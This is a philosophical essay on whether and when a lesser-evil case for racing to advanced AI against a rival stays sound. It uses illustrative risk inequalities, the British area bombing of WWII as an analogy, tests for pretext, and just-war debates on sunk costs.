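# When a lesser-evil case for racing to advanced AI ends, and how its reasons change

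## The lesser-evil argument for racing and how it can stop being true

The lesser-evil argument for racing defends developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) faster than would be safest in order to be ahead of a rival. People who make it usually accept that haste is dangerous but think it would be worse if a hostile rival got there first. In current debate, the racer is normally the United States or one of its AI companies, and the rival is China. The goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or superintelligence, which would go far beyond that. The argument rests on claims about how strong the rival is, how much haste helps and how dangerous haste is. All of these can change from one year to the next, so the argument can be sound for a while and then stop being sound.

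In September 2026, President Donald Trump summed up the argument for racing as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He added that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as an example of the American narrative that a race is already under way. Another example is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

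The slogan rests on the idea that nobody could stop the first state to build strong enough AI once it had done so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider any AI that would give a state this advantage a plausible target of the race.

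### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A rival will build advanced AI, whatever one does oneself.
2. The rival's victory would be far worse than one's own.
3. Racing makes the rival's victory less likely.
4. The danger that racing adds is smaller than the danger it averts.
5. No safer course would do as well.

Defenders of racing commonly treat the rival's effort as fixed. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, reports that they more often claim China would race anyway than argue that an American race is worthwhile even if it provokes a Chinese one. Mateusz finds little support for the claim that China would race anyway. As of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and was mostly interested in particular applications. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also judge that China does not yet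 appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the blunter claim that the US-China race began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that the real contest is among American companies. These assessments don't show how Chinese leaders would respond to an American crash programme. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes the other will. If they are right, whether the rival races depends partly on the racer's own conduct.

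According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people usually fear a rival's victory because an authoritarian state might use its advantage to dominate the world permanently, abolishing free elections and entrenching totalitarian control. They point out that losing the race would be much less terrible if AI gave the winner no decisive advantage. People will disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be, but we can assume the worst for the sake of argument, because the other premises of the case for racing can fail while that one stays true.

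Mateusz divides the claim that racing helps into three: the advanced AI being sought is possible, the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment, and the effort remains the best bet after other countries react. The third is the hardest to establish. China might respond with a matching programme, try to hinder the American one, or even strike first. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one party can win, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States.

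They also list three dangers of racing: the rival may overtake, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make a race attractive, above all that the winner gains a decisive military advantage, also make it extremely dangerous. This seems to me the most awkward point for a defender of racing.

An AI system powerful enough to let one state dominate a nuclear-armed rival would also be hard for its makers to correct if it went wrong. Anyone who argues that losing the race would be disastrous because AI will be that powerful is therefore usually also implying that an accident would be more serious.

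### What a lesser-evil justification permits

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), by Jonathan Parry and Helen Frowe, contrasts the two main ways moral philosophers justify harming someone. One is that the person is liable to the harm, as a murderer is when his victim fights back, because he has lost his right not to be harmed. The other is that the harm is a lesser evil. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one workman. The workman has done nothing to lose his rights, so if the bystander may divert the trolley, it is because killing one is a lesser evil than letting five die.

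Racing needs a lesser-evil justification because most of the people it puts at risk threaten nobody. An uncontrolled AI would endanger people in Brazil and Kenya as much as people in Beijing.

The workman keeps his right even when harming him is justified, so he, or his survivors if he dies, can claim compensation. His right also means that a small net gain is not enough to justify the harm. The encyclopedia entry requires a "substantial disparity" between the harm done and the good achieved, and McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* likewise requires the harm to a bystander to be substantially less than the harm prevented.

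It is unsettled how large the margin must be. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, holds that unintended harm is easier to justify than intended harm. This favors a smaller margin, since no developer intends to lose control of its systems. But Rodin also finds lesser-evil justifications much harder to come by when nobody could compensate the victims, most clearly when they have died, which favors a larger one. Nobody could be compensated after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

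Rodin's account also explains why a lesser-evil justification can end. He identifies fourteen factors that bear on defensive harm, and most only add weight to one side or the other. But a lesser-evil justification requires two of them, the magnitude of the threatened harm and its probability, so if the threat disappears, no other factor can replace it. The disappearance of the threat is the plainest example of an expiry condition, a fact that would end a justification that had held until then. The balance can also tip against the justification long before the threat reaches zero.

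A new alternative can have the same effect. Defenders must compare the available ways to avert a threat, including each one's chance of success. In the encyclopedia's example, a victim has a 0.9 chance of surviving by killing an attacker and a 0.1 chance by breaking the attacker's arm, so killing seems necessary. If breaking the arm gave a 0.7 chance, killing perhaps would not seem necessary. Likewise, a race that was necessary when no agreement was on offer may stop being necessary once the rival accepts limits that others can check.

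Some philosophers go further and treat the lesser evil as a duty. *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (Frowe 2018) argues that cases such as the trolley problem are rescue cases, so a person ordinarily must save the greater number if she can do so without sacrificing too much herself. Most people who have considered the question think the bystander may divert the trolley but need not. If Frowe is right, a government with a sound lesser-evil case for racing would ordinarily have a duty to race, and that duty would end when the case stopped being sound.

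### The test

One inequality brings most of this together. Racing passes only if

(q0 − q1) · D > k · (c1 − c0) · X

Here q0 is the chance that the rival wins if one stops, q1 is that chance if one races, and D is the harm of the rival's victory. The chance of losing control of anyone's AI, including the rival's, is c0 if one stops and c1 if one races, and X is the harm of that loss. The margin k is greater than 1 because the harm averted must more than slightly exceed the harm risked.

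Suppose that q0 = 0.30, q1 = 0.10, D = 40, c0 = 0.03, c1 = 0.08, X = 100 and k = 1.5. Racing cuts the rival's chance of winning by 0.20, which multiplied by 40 gives 8. It raises the chance of losing control by 0.05, which multiplied by 100 and then by 1.5 gives 7.5. Racing passes narrowly, because 8 is more than 7.5. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument can hold even when D is smaller than X, because it compares changes in risk and does not claim that a rival's victory would be worse than losing control of AI.

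| Case | Changed values | Harm averted | Harm risked, with margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | none | 8 | 7.5 | passes |
| The rival stalls | q0 = 0.12, q1 = 0.05 | 2.8 | 7.5 | fails |
| Safety fails | c1 = 0.15 | 8 | 18 | fails |
| Racing no longer helps | q0 = 0.60, q1 = 0.55 | 2 | 7.5 | fails |
| Stopping is nearly as dangerous | c0 = 0.07 | 8 | 1.5 | passes |

When the rival stalls, racing removes little danger because the rival poses little. When safety fails, the rival is as threatening as before, but racing has become too dangerous to justify. As the fourth case shows, the argument for racing can also stop holding when the rival is more likely than ever to win, if one's own speed barely affects the outcome.

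A lead over the rival does not by itself lower q0, the rival's chance of winning *if one stops racing*. A defender of racing can always reply that the rival is behind only because the race continues. This reply is strong if the rival could close the gap quickly, and much weaker if it lacks the means to catch up at all.

The last row gives the best answer to worries about safety. If a less careful developer would take over the lead, stopping would leave the world nearly as exposed to loss of control, so racing would add little danger. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about c0, that is, about what others would do if the leader stopped.

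The base case is also fragile. It fails if c1 rises above about 0.083, or if k rises above 1.6. In discussions of the trolley problem, philosophers often suppose that killing one person is justified only if it saves about five, and a margin of 5 would put the cost side at 25. A defender of racing can answer that the trolley kills one person for the sake of others, whereas many of the people a race endangers would also suffer if the rival won. That overlap supports a smaller margin, but it doesn't show how small.

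The inequality leaves out war. If racing adds one percentage point to the chance of a war as bad as the rival's victory, its expected harm rises by 0.6 to 8.1, and the inequality no longer holds in the base case. The inequality also leaves out the medical and economic gains of faster AI, but anyone who relies on those is arguing for speed itself, and that argument would apply even without a rival.

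Satisfying the inequality also doesn't show that racing is better than every safer course, because the inequality compares racing only with stopping. Suppose a slower programme would leave the rival a 0.15 chance of winning and carry a 0.04 chance of losing control. Compared with stopping, it averts 6 in expected harm and adds 1.5, so it passes. If its values replace q0 and c0, racing averts only a further 2 and adds 6. Racing is therefore worse than the slower programme, even though it is better than stopping.

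### Expired, never sound, or excused

A justification for racing can expire only if it once held. If racing passed the test one year and the rival stalled the next, the developer acted permissibly in the first year and needs a new reason in the second. But if China was not racing and would not have raced, q0 was low from the start and the justification never held, even if it seems to expire when the mistake is discovered.

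The two cases are easy to confuse because the developer may have had the same evidence in both. Philosophers distinguish what is permissible given the facts from what is permissible given a person's evidence. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, then comes to her door, and she takes aim at him. Her evidence supports defending herself, but the man is no threat. In *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, Bazargan (2014) describes people who impose a risk on such grounds as "epistemically justified but mistaken", and still holds them liable to some harm, in proportion to the risk and to their responsibility for it. A government that raced on credible but false intelligence would be in a similar position.

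American criminal law makes a related distinction. The textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) describes the "choice of evils" defence in the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal statutes. The accused must believe that the conduct was necessary to avoid harm, but a judge or jury, not the accused, decides which harm was the lesser. Under the Code, the harm avoided need only be greater than the harm caused, without the extra margin that the philosophers require.

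A premise that was false at the start can also become true because of the race. Mateusz warns that an American programme might start the race it was meant to respond to. Racing might then pass the lesser-evil test, because the rival would now be a real threat. Rodin counts the defender's responsibility for the threat among the factors that weaken a justification, but doesn't treat it as decisive. A developer that provoked its rival would therefore have a weaker case than one whose rival was already racing, even if the numbers were the same.

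Justifying an act means showing that it was permissible, while excusing it means conceding that it was wrong but denying that the agent deserves full blame, for instance because of coercion or a reasonable mistake. The encyclopedia article *Justification* therefore reports dissatisfaction with treating self-defence as merely excused, since defensive force does not seem wrongful in the first place. A developer that misread its rival in good faith may have an excuse for what it did before it learned the truth, but that excuse does not cover what it does afterwards.

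## Does the justification end with the first threat or pass to a new one?

When a developer races to beat a rival, the rival may drop out. The developer can then stop, slow down, or carry on for a different reason, for example that another country may take the rival's place. Some people hold that a permission to do harm covers only the threat that created it and ends when that threat ends. Others hold that each decision to continue should be judged separately, so a new threat can justify a programme just as the old one did. The British bombing of German cities in the Second World War is a useful case for both views, because it went on for years while the reasons for it changed.

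### A permission tied to its threat

The political theorist Michael Walzer regards deliberate attacks on civilians as violations of their rights, but in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he makes an exception for what he calls, after Winston Churchill, a supreme emergency. The danger must be imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". The threat of losing territory or paying heavy indemnities doesn't qualify, but the threat of a Nazi victory did. Even then, leaders may not attack civilians while they have other means of fighting and winning.

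On Walzer's account, Britain was in a supreme emergency from the defeat of France in the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. In November 1940, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command was told simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 its orders were to aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories. More accurate bombing was hardly possible at the time. British bombers could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that just a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer describes the decision to bomb cities as a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil. He thinks a leader with no other way to avoid the evil had to make the wager, though the bombing was still a crime.

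Walzer takes his end date from a statement Churchill made in July 1942. Churchill recalled that, when Britain was fighting alone, it had said it would win by shattering Germany with bombing. Since then, he said, Russian resistance and American entry into the war had opened other possibilities. Walzer thinks Britain should have stopped bombing cities at that point. Churchill thought it would be a mistake to abandon the original idea, and the raids continued into the spring of 1945.

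Walzer puts the German dead at about 300,000, most of them civilians, and holds that the great majority of those civilians died after the emergency had passed. The Hamburg firestorm, which the journalist Geoffrey Wheatcroft says killed more than 40,000 people in one night, came in July 1943, a year after the emergency ended by Walzer's account.

The argument for the bombing also changed. Between 1942 and 1945 its defenders claimed that it would end the war sooner and with fewer deaths. Walzer doubts this, and says it would not have justified the bombing even if true. In his view the prospect of disaster can override the rules of war, but the prospect of a faster or more complete victory cannot. A defender of racing who first warns of domination by a hostile rival, and later argues that faster AI will save lives, has made a similar change. The later claim may be correct and still be too weak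 to justify the same risks.

Some critics think Walzer's permission never existed. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, points out that Britain was not really alone in 1940, since it had considerable help from Australia, Canada and India. He also argues that the Royal Air Force (RAF) itself had created the supposed dilemma. Its leaders had favoured striking enemy industry and civilian morale since 1918. In the early 1930s, the RAF officer John Slessor argued for attacking supply lines and supporting armies in the field instead. Bellamy thinks the government would have had many more options in 1940 if Slessor's views had prevailed.

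Bellamy's history is a good reason to doubt that the emergency alone explains the bombing. It is a weaker reason to think that Britain had a good alternative in 1940, because a government can't fight with the air force it should have built ten years earlier. Similarly, a developer that neglected safer ways of dealing with a rival might have no better option left, and would be partly to blame for that.

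Other critics accept that there was an emergency but think it ended later. Harmon (1991), in *Are We Beasts?*, thinks area bombing was defensible when it began in 1942 and became wrong once the Allies were more powerful than Nazi Germany. He dates this to around the end of 1944, when Allied armies were on the edge of Germany, and better navigation and control of the air had made accurate daylight raids effective.

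The two dates are more than two years apart, mostly because Walzer and Harmon set different standards for an alternative to the bombing. Walzer thinks even "a reasonable chance of another way" obliges a leader to stop killing civilians, and by July 1942 there was such a chance. Harmon chooses a date when the alternatives were clearly working. The invasion of France was still two years away in the summer of 1942, so anyone who requires an alternative to be as good as the bombing had seemed will find Walzer's date too early.

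Walzer's low bar for stopping makes sense for deliberate killing. The risk from racing is unintended, so a defender of racing can reasonably ask for a better alternative before stopping. It would be unreasonable to wait until the rival is beaten, though, because the lesser-evil argument requires that no safer course would do as well. By either standard, the bombing continued after it had stopped being permissible.

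### The case for renewal

The case for letting a programme answer a new threat begins with the long time it takes to build capabilities. Harmon writes that in 1939, after years of trying to stay at peace, Britain's only offensive arm powerful enough to strike Germany was the long-range bomber. The army was soon driven from the Continent, and a naval blockade would have taken years. Had Britain kept a wider range of forces in peacetime, it would have had better options in 1940 than bombing cities. Dismantling a capability when its first threat disappears can therefore leave a country with worse choices later.

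Threats are also hard to foresee. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Churchill gained two reasons for bombing that he had not had when the bombing of cities began. Raids on Germany could draw fighter aircraft back from the Eastern Front, and they could help persuade Stalin to stay in the war. The second reason mattered a great deal to the British government, which remembered that Russia's separate peace in the First World War had freed a million German troops. These were serious reasons, and it would have been foolish to ignore them just because they arose after the programme had started.

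Harmon also lists the objections that a proposal to stop the bombing around the start of 1945 would have faced. Nobody knew how much more damage Germany could take before it gave in. The air offensive was tying down 850,000 able-bodied German men, and well over a million other people, in air defence, repairs and similar work. Japan was still undefeated, and German rockets were landing on Britain. He takes these objections seriously but still concludes that the Allies should have abandoned indiscriminate bombing, since they could have used their aircraft against armies and supply lines instead.

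Walzer's chapter on nuclear deterrence provides perhaps the best support for renewal. He argues that a state can defend itself against an enemy willing to use nuclear weapons only by threatening to reply in kind. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition," he writes, and he adds that the enemy's ideology makes little difference. This justification passes easily from one adversary to the next because it never depended on who the adversary was. Although Walzer thinks Britain's permission ended after two years, he accepts a reason for keeping nuclear weapons that has no end date, because he thinks deterrence is a bad way of coping but may be the only practical one.

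Walzer can hold both views because the bombing killed people every week it continued, while deterrence has so far been bloodless and people live ordinary lives under it. Racing falls somewhere in between. Like deterrence, it may never harm anyone. But each more powerful system adds a chance of losing control, so the danger grows as the race goes on, whereas a nuclear arsenal can deter without growing.

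This suggests separating having a capability from continuing to use or expand it. Harmon's and Walzer's arguments mainly support having it. Britain could have kept its bombers and crews after 1942 and aimed them at oil refineries, which Walzer says many experts think would have ended the war sooner. An AI developer can keep its data centres, staff and existing models without training a more dangerous model every few months, but it would lose ground to developers that carry on. The difficulty of rebuilding is therefore a reason to keep racing only if the developer could not recover that ground before a new threat matured.

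One worry about renewal is that another threat can always be found. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, reports Stephen Nathanson's objection that people tend to see any urgent threat as a supreme emergency. Nathanson says many Americans would have applied the phrase to the attacks of September 11, 2001, though they fell far short of Walzer's standard. Primoratz answers that people can misapply any moral rule. He proposes a narrower one, under which only the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its land could justify attacking civilians. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, thinks Walzer's doctrine is already "tightly cabined". On either view, the safeguard is how serious a threat must be, and a new threat could meet that standard.

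*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether one's enemies could also invoke the idea. If American developers may transfer their justification from China to the next threatening country, Chinese developers may do the same with theirs. Each side's standing readiness then becomes a new threat to the other. Defenders of renewing the justification can accept this, but they should count the rival's likely response as a reason against continuing.

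A new reason must also pass the lesser-evil test on its own numbers, without counting the old justification. In the illustrative base case above, racing averted an expected harm of 8 and caused one of 7.5. If a rival whose victory would be half as bad replaces the first, and nothing else changes, racing averts only 4 and no longer passes the test.

Once renewal is limited in this way, much of the disagreement disappears. Walzer would presumably have accepted a second emergency if another threat as grave as Nazism had arisen and bombing had been the only answer. The remaining dispute is over what to do until someone has made the new case. On the tied view, the programme should stop, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat thought when he left the atomic bomb project in 1944. Defenders of renewal would keep it running while they look for a new justification. The tied view seems the better default for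 racing, because running the programme is itself dangerous, but a defender of renewal can reasonably ask for a slowdown instead of a full stop when a new threat is plausibly close.

### What a change of reasons proves

A new reason can be sound whatever its origin, and judging a claim false because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. If a doctor prescribes a drug because its manufacturer paid for her holiday, the drug may still be the right one, and the way to find out is to look at the patient and the trials. Similarly, a general who wants to keep his command may give a sound argument for keeping it.

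The patient still has reason to get a second opinion. The holiday doesn't change the drug's effects, but it gives anyone who can't read the trials less reason to trust the doctor's word. Similarly, a change of reasons can't show that the stated reason is wrong, but it can be evidence that the reason is a pretext and doesn't explain why the programme continues.

How strongly a replacement reason suggests pretext depends on how often genuine new reasons arise. Suppose an observer initially sees a 30 percent chance that a developer would continue regardless of the facts. When one reason fails, such a developer will offer another, say, 90 percent of the time. A developer that would stop without an adequate reason will have a new one only if a new threat has arisen, say 20 percent of the time. After one replacement, the observer should put the chance of pretext at about 66 percent (0.27 divided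 by 0.41), and after a second, at about 90 percent.

These figures are invented, and they assume that each replacement is independent of the last. If serious threats are so common that a sincere developer would have a new reason 70 percent of the time, the same two replacements raise the chance of pretext only from 30 percent to 36 and then 41 percent. A change of reasons is therefore stronger evidence of pretext to people who think serious threats are rare than to people who think they are common, so disagreements about pretext are partly disagreements about how common such threats are.

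In the preface to the 2006 edition of his book, Walzer complains that the Bush administration's case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was "another day, another reason". All of the reasons, he notes, led to the conclusion that the United States had to replace the Iraqi government. If the case were a pretext, one would expect the reasons to change while the conclusion stayed the same. Walzer also argues that the character of a regime is not by itself a just cause for war, and that inspections, an embargo and no-fly zones had already prevented Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction. If these arguments are right, the invasion was unjustified even if every official was sincere.

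Whether the stated reason is a pretext still matters in practice. The public often can't check what a developer or an intelligence agency says about a rival, so it has to decide how far to trust them. And if something other than the stated reason keeps a programme going, the programme will probably continue when that reason no longer holds. A promise to stop once the rival is beaten then gives little assurance, even if the case for continuing is good today.

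### Four tests for pretext

Four questions help to tell a real new reason from a pretext:

1. Did anyone responsible for the programme state the new reason before the old one failed?
2. Did the programme change in size or design to fit the new reason?
3. Would the new reason have justified starting the programme from nothing?
4. Do the people who gain from the programme supply the reason?

A bad answer to one of these questions can have an innocent explanation, but several together are much harder to explain away. For the bombing of German cities, the answers are mixed.

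The case for bombing to help the Soviet armies does fairly well on timing. Churchill promised Stalin in July 1941 that he would use air power to take some of the strain off them, a year before the date at which Walzer ends the emergency. This reason was on record while the old one still held, so it was not invented later as a replacement.

But a statement that comes too early can point the other way. Bellamy quotes the chief of the British air staff arguing in 1918 that bombing densely populated industrial centres would "go far to destroy the morale of the operatives". If the people in charge wanted a programme long before the threat appeared, the threat may have been a pretext, and the supposedly new reason may have been the original one. The reasons Americans have given for accelerating AI since 2017 need checking in both directions.

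The programme's design changed only in part. Before the invasion of France in June 1944, Bomber Command shifted much of its effort to railways and other military targets. Yet the campaign against workers' homes, which by Harmon's account took half of its effort and resources, continued in reduced form almost to the end of the war. By then bombers had already devastated 80 percent of the urban areas on the target list of Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, and Harmon asks how destroying the other 20 percent could have brought victory. It is a bad sign when a programme keeps working through its old list after its purpose has supposedly changed.

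An AI system's design will often reveal little about its purpose, since one large model can serve medicine, business and war with modest changes. The pace of work should be more informative, because a developer that now claims only to be guarding against a distant rival does not need to go as fast as one with a close competitor.

Asking whether anyone would start the programme from nothing exposes reasons that seem adequate only because it already exists. In 1944 George Orwell defended the bombing on the ground that it made civilians feel the effects of a war they had supported, and so made future wars less likely. Walzer doubts that this reason would have led anyone to *begin* bombing cities, and calls it "an apology after the fact". The argument about shortening the war is somewhat stronger, since a government might conceivably build a bomber force for that purpose. But it is hard to believe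 that anyone would have started burning cities in early 1945 to shorten a war that was already nearly won.

This test can be too strict. Continuing may be sensible where starting would not be, if most of the money has been spent and going on would do little further harm. But in a race to advanced AI, the most dangerous systems have yet to be built, so a reason too weak to justify starting the race is unlikely to justify continuing it.

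Harris, whose command carried out the destruction of cities, argued to the end that it would shorten the war. Walzer says that Harris sometimes sounds in his memoirs "like a bureaucrat defending his function and his office", but adds, fairly, that he was also defending a sincere view of how to win. People who run a programme usually believe in it, and they often know more about it than anyone else, so excluding their arguments would exclude much of the expertise.

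A better test is whether people who see the same facts but gain nothing from the programme also accept the reason for it. The bombing of Germany did poorly on this test. In 1942 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. A group of scientists sharply attacked his figures, but the bombing of residential districts went ahead.

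## Whether costs already incurred count when deciding to continue

Philosophers disagree about whether costs already incurred should affect the decision to continue a programme. In a war these costs include lives lost, and in a race to advanced AI they include money spent and the danger people have been put in. The debate has mostly been about wars and belongs to jus ex bello, the ethics of whether and how to end a war already begun. The name comes from Darrel Moellendorf's *Jus ex Bello* (2008). David Rodin, who developed similar ideas at about the same time, prefers the term jus terminatio.

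### How a war can become wrong to continue, or right to finish

Just war theorists usually require a war to have a just cause and a reasonable chance of success, to be a last resort, and to be proportionate, meaning that the injustice it answers outweighs the harm it does. Moellendorf argues that a war can meet all four conditions when it starts and later become wrong to continue, and that a war that failed one of them at the start can become right to finish.

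A war's chance of success can fall even if nobody made a mistake. An army may lose a battle it was likely to win, or popular support that there was good reason to expect may not appear. Fighting also produces new evidence, which can make victory look either more likely or less likely.

In *War Exit*, Fabre (2014) adds that a country need not stop fighting just because full victory is no longer possible. If an invaded country can now recover only 90 percent of the territory it is defending, it may fight on, provided that an invasion of that 90 percent alone would have been enough to justify war. If it could recover only a very small part, it should ordinarily stop.

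A just cause can appear after a war begins. Moellendorf's example is Iraq. Even if the 2003 invasion had no just cause, an American withdrawal a few years later might have led to the collapse of the Iraqi state and to ethnic cleansing, and preventing that could be a just cause for staying. He doesn't claim that it was one, and he warns that this kind of reason rests on a forecast. In a poll from the summer of 2007, 65 to 70 percent of Iraqis thought the American troop increase had made security worse, which suggests that the American presence may itself have been destabilising the country.

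Proportionality depends on the cause, so it changes when the cause does. A war that was too destructive as a way to replace a government might be proportionate as a way to prevent genocide. A government that went to war without trying to negotiate, however, can't go back and negotiate first, so Moellendorf replaces the condition of last resort with a duty to pursue diplomatic remedies. Under this duty, a government may fight on only if no diplomatic alternative is available, and it must try to create one when circumstances seem right. But if the war has closed off the diplomatic options that existed before it, fighting that was unnecessary at the start may have become necessary.

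Rodin accepts that leaders may sometimes have to continue a war they should never have started, but he thinks they still do wrong by continuing. He compares them to someone who wrongfully dangles a person out of a window, then repents and finds he isn't strong enough to pull the victim in. He must not let go, yet on Rodin's view the dangling still wrongs the victim. In *Ending Wars*, Moellendorf (2015) replies that a passer-by who grabbed the victim and held on while shouting for help would do nothing wrong, so the repentant man, who is now doing the same thing for the same purpose, does nothing wrong either. Moellendorf seems right about the holding on, but the repentant man still owes the victim something that the passer-by doesn't, because he put the victim out of the window.

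### Ninety dead, and twenty more to win

Suppose a government correctly judges that a war's aim is worth up to 100 deaths among people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. Through bad luck, 90 such people have died and the aim is still unachieved. A sound estimate is that winning would kill 20 more, for a total of 110.

Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, takes four possible answers from the philosopher Victor Tadros and fits them into one formula:

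remaining budget = original budget − (deaths so far × x)

Here x is the weight of a past death relative to a future one. On the Quota view x is 100 percent, so every past death counts in full against the budget. On the Prospect view x is zero, so past deaths don't count. On the Discount view x is between the two. On the Addition view x is negative, because past deaths count *in favour* of going on.

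| View | Weight of a past death | Deaths still allowed | May the war go on for 20 more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 100% | 10 | no |
| Discount, steep | 95% | 14.5 | no |
| Discount, milder | 80% | 28 | yes |
| Prospect | 0 | 100 | yes |
| Addition | −20% | 118 | yes |

Under Discount, the war must stop if a past death counts for more than about 89 percent of a future one (80 divided by 90), and nobody can measure that weight so precisely.

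### Looking only forward

McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, defends the Prospect view. He holds that proportionality depends only on what is still to come, except possibly for past losses that victory could partly redeem. Rodin also recommends looking forward. Suppose a war's aim is worth 100 deaths, 90 people have already died, and finishing would bring 20 more deaths. If the government stops, 90 people have died for nothing. If it finishes, 110 people have died for an aim worth 100 deaths, which is bad but much better. The 90 deaths have happened either way, so the decision depends only on whether the aim is worth 20 more. Rodin still accepts that the war as a whole was not worthwhile. In *The war trap* (2015), he describes a "sunk costs dilemma", in which an agent may contribute to a project that is unjust all things considered because the contribution is justified from now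 on.

McMahan supports the view with a trolley case. Assume that a bystander may kill at most three people to save five. She flips the switch, and a malfunction causes an explosion that kills three people nearby. She repairs the switch in time to try again, and diverting the trolley will now kill one more person and save the five. McMahan thinks she should do it. Moellendorf replies that she is choosing between killing three while letting five die and killing four to save five, and that the second option is disproportionate by assumption. But three of those deaths have already happened, and his description assumes that they should affect her choice, which is the point in dispute.

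Fabre's objection has more force. She imagines a defensive war that is proportionate at up to 15,000 deaths. After 10,000 deaths and negligible gains, victory is expected to take 8,000 more. If the government may now ignore the deaths so far, 3,000 people lose the protection that the original limit gave them. Leaders could always announce that from now on victory will take fewer deaths than the original limit, and the limit would then constrain very little. Moellendorf raises the same worry in general terms, arguing that a war fought this way has, in principle, no stopping point. In the worked case, the 20 deaths might fail to bring victory, and then another 20 might fail too, with each round justified on its own.

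Uzan replies with a calculation about a trolley heading for five people and a lever that works by chance. Half the time the lever sends the trolley to a safe stop, and half the time it kills one person and the trolley comes round again. Someone who keeps pulling until it works could in theory kill any number of people, but the expected number is one, because long runs of failures are rare. The chance of 100 or more deaths is about one in 10^30. If the lever works only 10 percent of the time, the expected number of deaths rises to nine, for a benefit that justifies one, so someone who properly counts the deaths to expect from future pulls will never start.

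For Uzan, the real danger is misuse, because leaders overestimate their odds. McMahan thinks that a government that keeps misjudging how much harm winning will take is almost certainly incompetent or biased, not just unlucky. Uzan would also require leaders who have used up the original budget to find out why their estimate was wrong before deciding anything else. If the first 90 deaths had achieved only a tenth of the aim, achieving the rest at the same rate would take 810 more. All four views would then imply that the war should end, unless past deaths had an extreme weight under Addition.

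Lazar (2018), in *Moral Sunk Costs*, accepts that the expected cost stays finite but still thinks it must at some point become wrong to run the same risk again for the same five people. He holds this even for an imagined lever whose odds are objective and known, so that nobody is misjudging them.

### A fixed limit

The Quota view avoids this by setting the limit once, before the fighting starts. Uzan compares its adherents to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast. One reason Moellendorf gives for the view is that it treats everyone who dies as equal, whether they die on the first day or the last.

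Quota can forbid a rescue that would cause little further harm. Suppose 100 people have died in the worked case and one more death would now secure an aim worth 100. Under Quota, the government must abandon the aim. In one of Lazar's cases, the expected further harm is even smaller. A lever has already killed one person, the most that saving five can justify, and the next pull has a 0.999 probability of saving the five. Quota still forbids pulling it. Moellendorf suggests that such cases show the original limit was slightly too low. Lazar replies that each further run of bad luck would require raising the limit again, until it was plainly no longer the original limit.

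Quota also protects less against bad leaders than it seems to. As Uzan points out, a government that declares its cause worth almost any sacrifice has set a quota it will never reach.

### Discounting and redeeming the dead

Lazar himself defends a version of the Discount view. We have reason to save people both because their well-being is valuable and because we owe them respect as equals. The value of their well-being is the same however many attempts have failed, but he thinks the reasons based on respect weaken as others suffer for their sake. Someone who has twice taken a grave moral risk for five people, and twice killed a bystander, has already shown the five respect and given them a fair chance. By the sixth attempt, more people may have died for the five than the five could ever compensate, even by giving up their own lives.

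The identity of the beneficiaries therefore matters. If five new people replace the original five after the first failure, Lazar thinks no discount applies, because nobody has yet died for the new five.

Lazar's version also differs from Uzan's formula in a way that affects long wars. If each past death has a fixed weight of 80 percent, a budget of 100 runs out after 125 deaths, and the government may then cause no more. On Lazar's account, the reasons to go on shrink towards a floor but never vanish, so a rescue that causes few enough deaths is always permissible. The weakness of his account is that he gives no discount rate. He thinks it is unlikely to be steep, which in the worked case would probably mean going on.

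The Addition view expresses the thought that people should not have died in vain. McMahan thinks that achieving a just cause can partly redeem the deaths of those who fought for it, for instance by comforting their parents. But he thinks redemption can't be the war's only aim and can justify killing only people who are liable to be killed, such as soldiers fighting for an unjust cause. Uzan would also let it justify the deaths of a very small number of people who aren't liable, but he sees the danger of going further. If each of the 90 deaths added 100 to the budget, the government could cause 9,100 more.

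Fabre thinks that redeeming past deaths can't help justify continuing a war. If redemption could justify killing by itself, soldiers would be allowed to kill people for the sake of the dead, whom nobody can protect any more. If it counts only when the original cause already justifies the killing, it adds nothing. Her second point overlooks that a consideration that can't justify a war alone might still decide a close case. But the redemption view is ugly because it allows more killing the worse a war has gone.

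Of the four views, the Prospect view seems right about what a well-informed and honest government should do in the worked case, because stopping before the last 20 deaths would leave the injustice in place and mean the first 90 people had died for nothing. The Quota view makes more sense as a rule for governments whose estimates outsiders have no reason to trust.

### Moral hazard in peace talks

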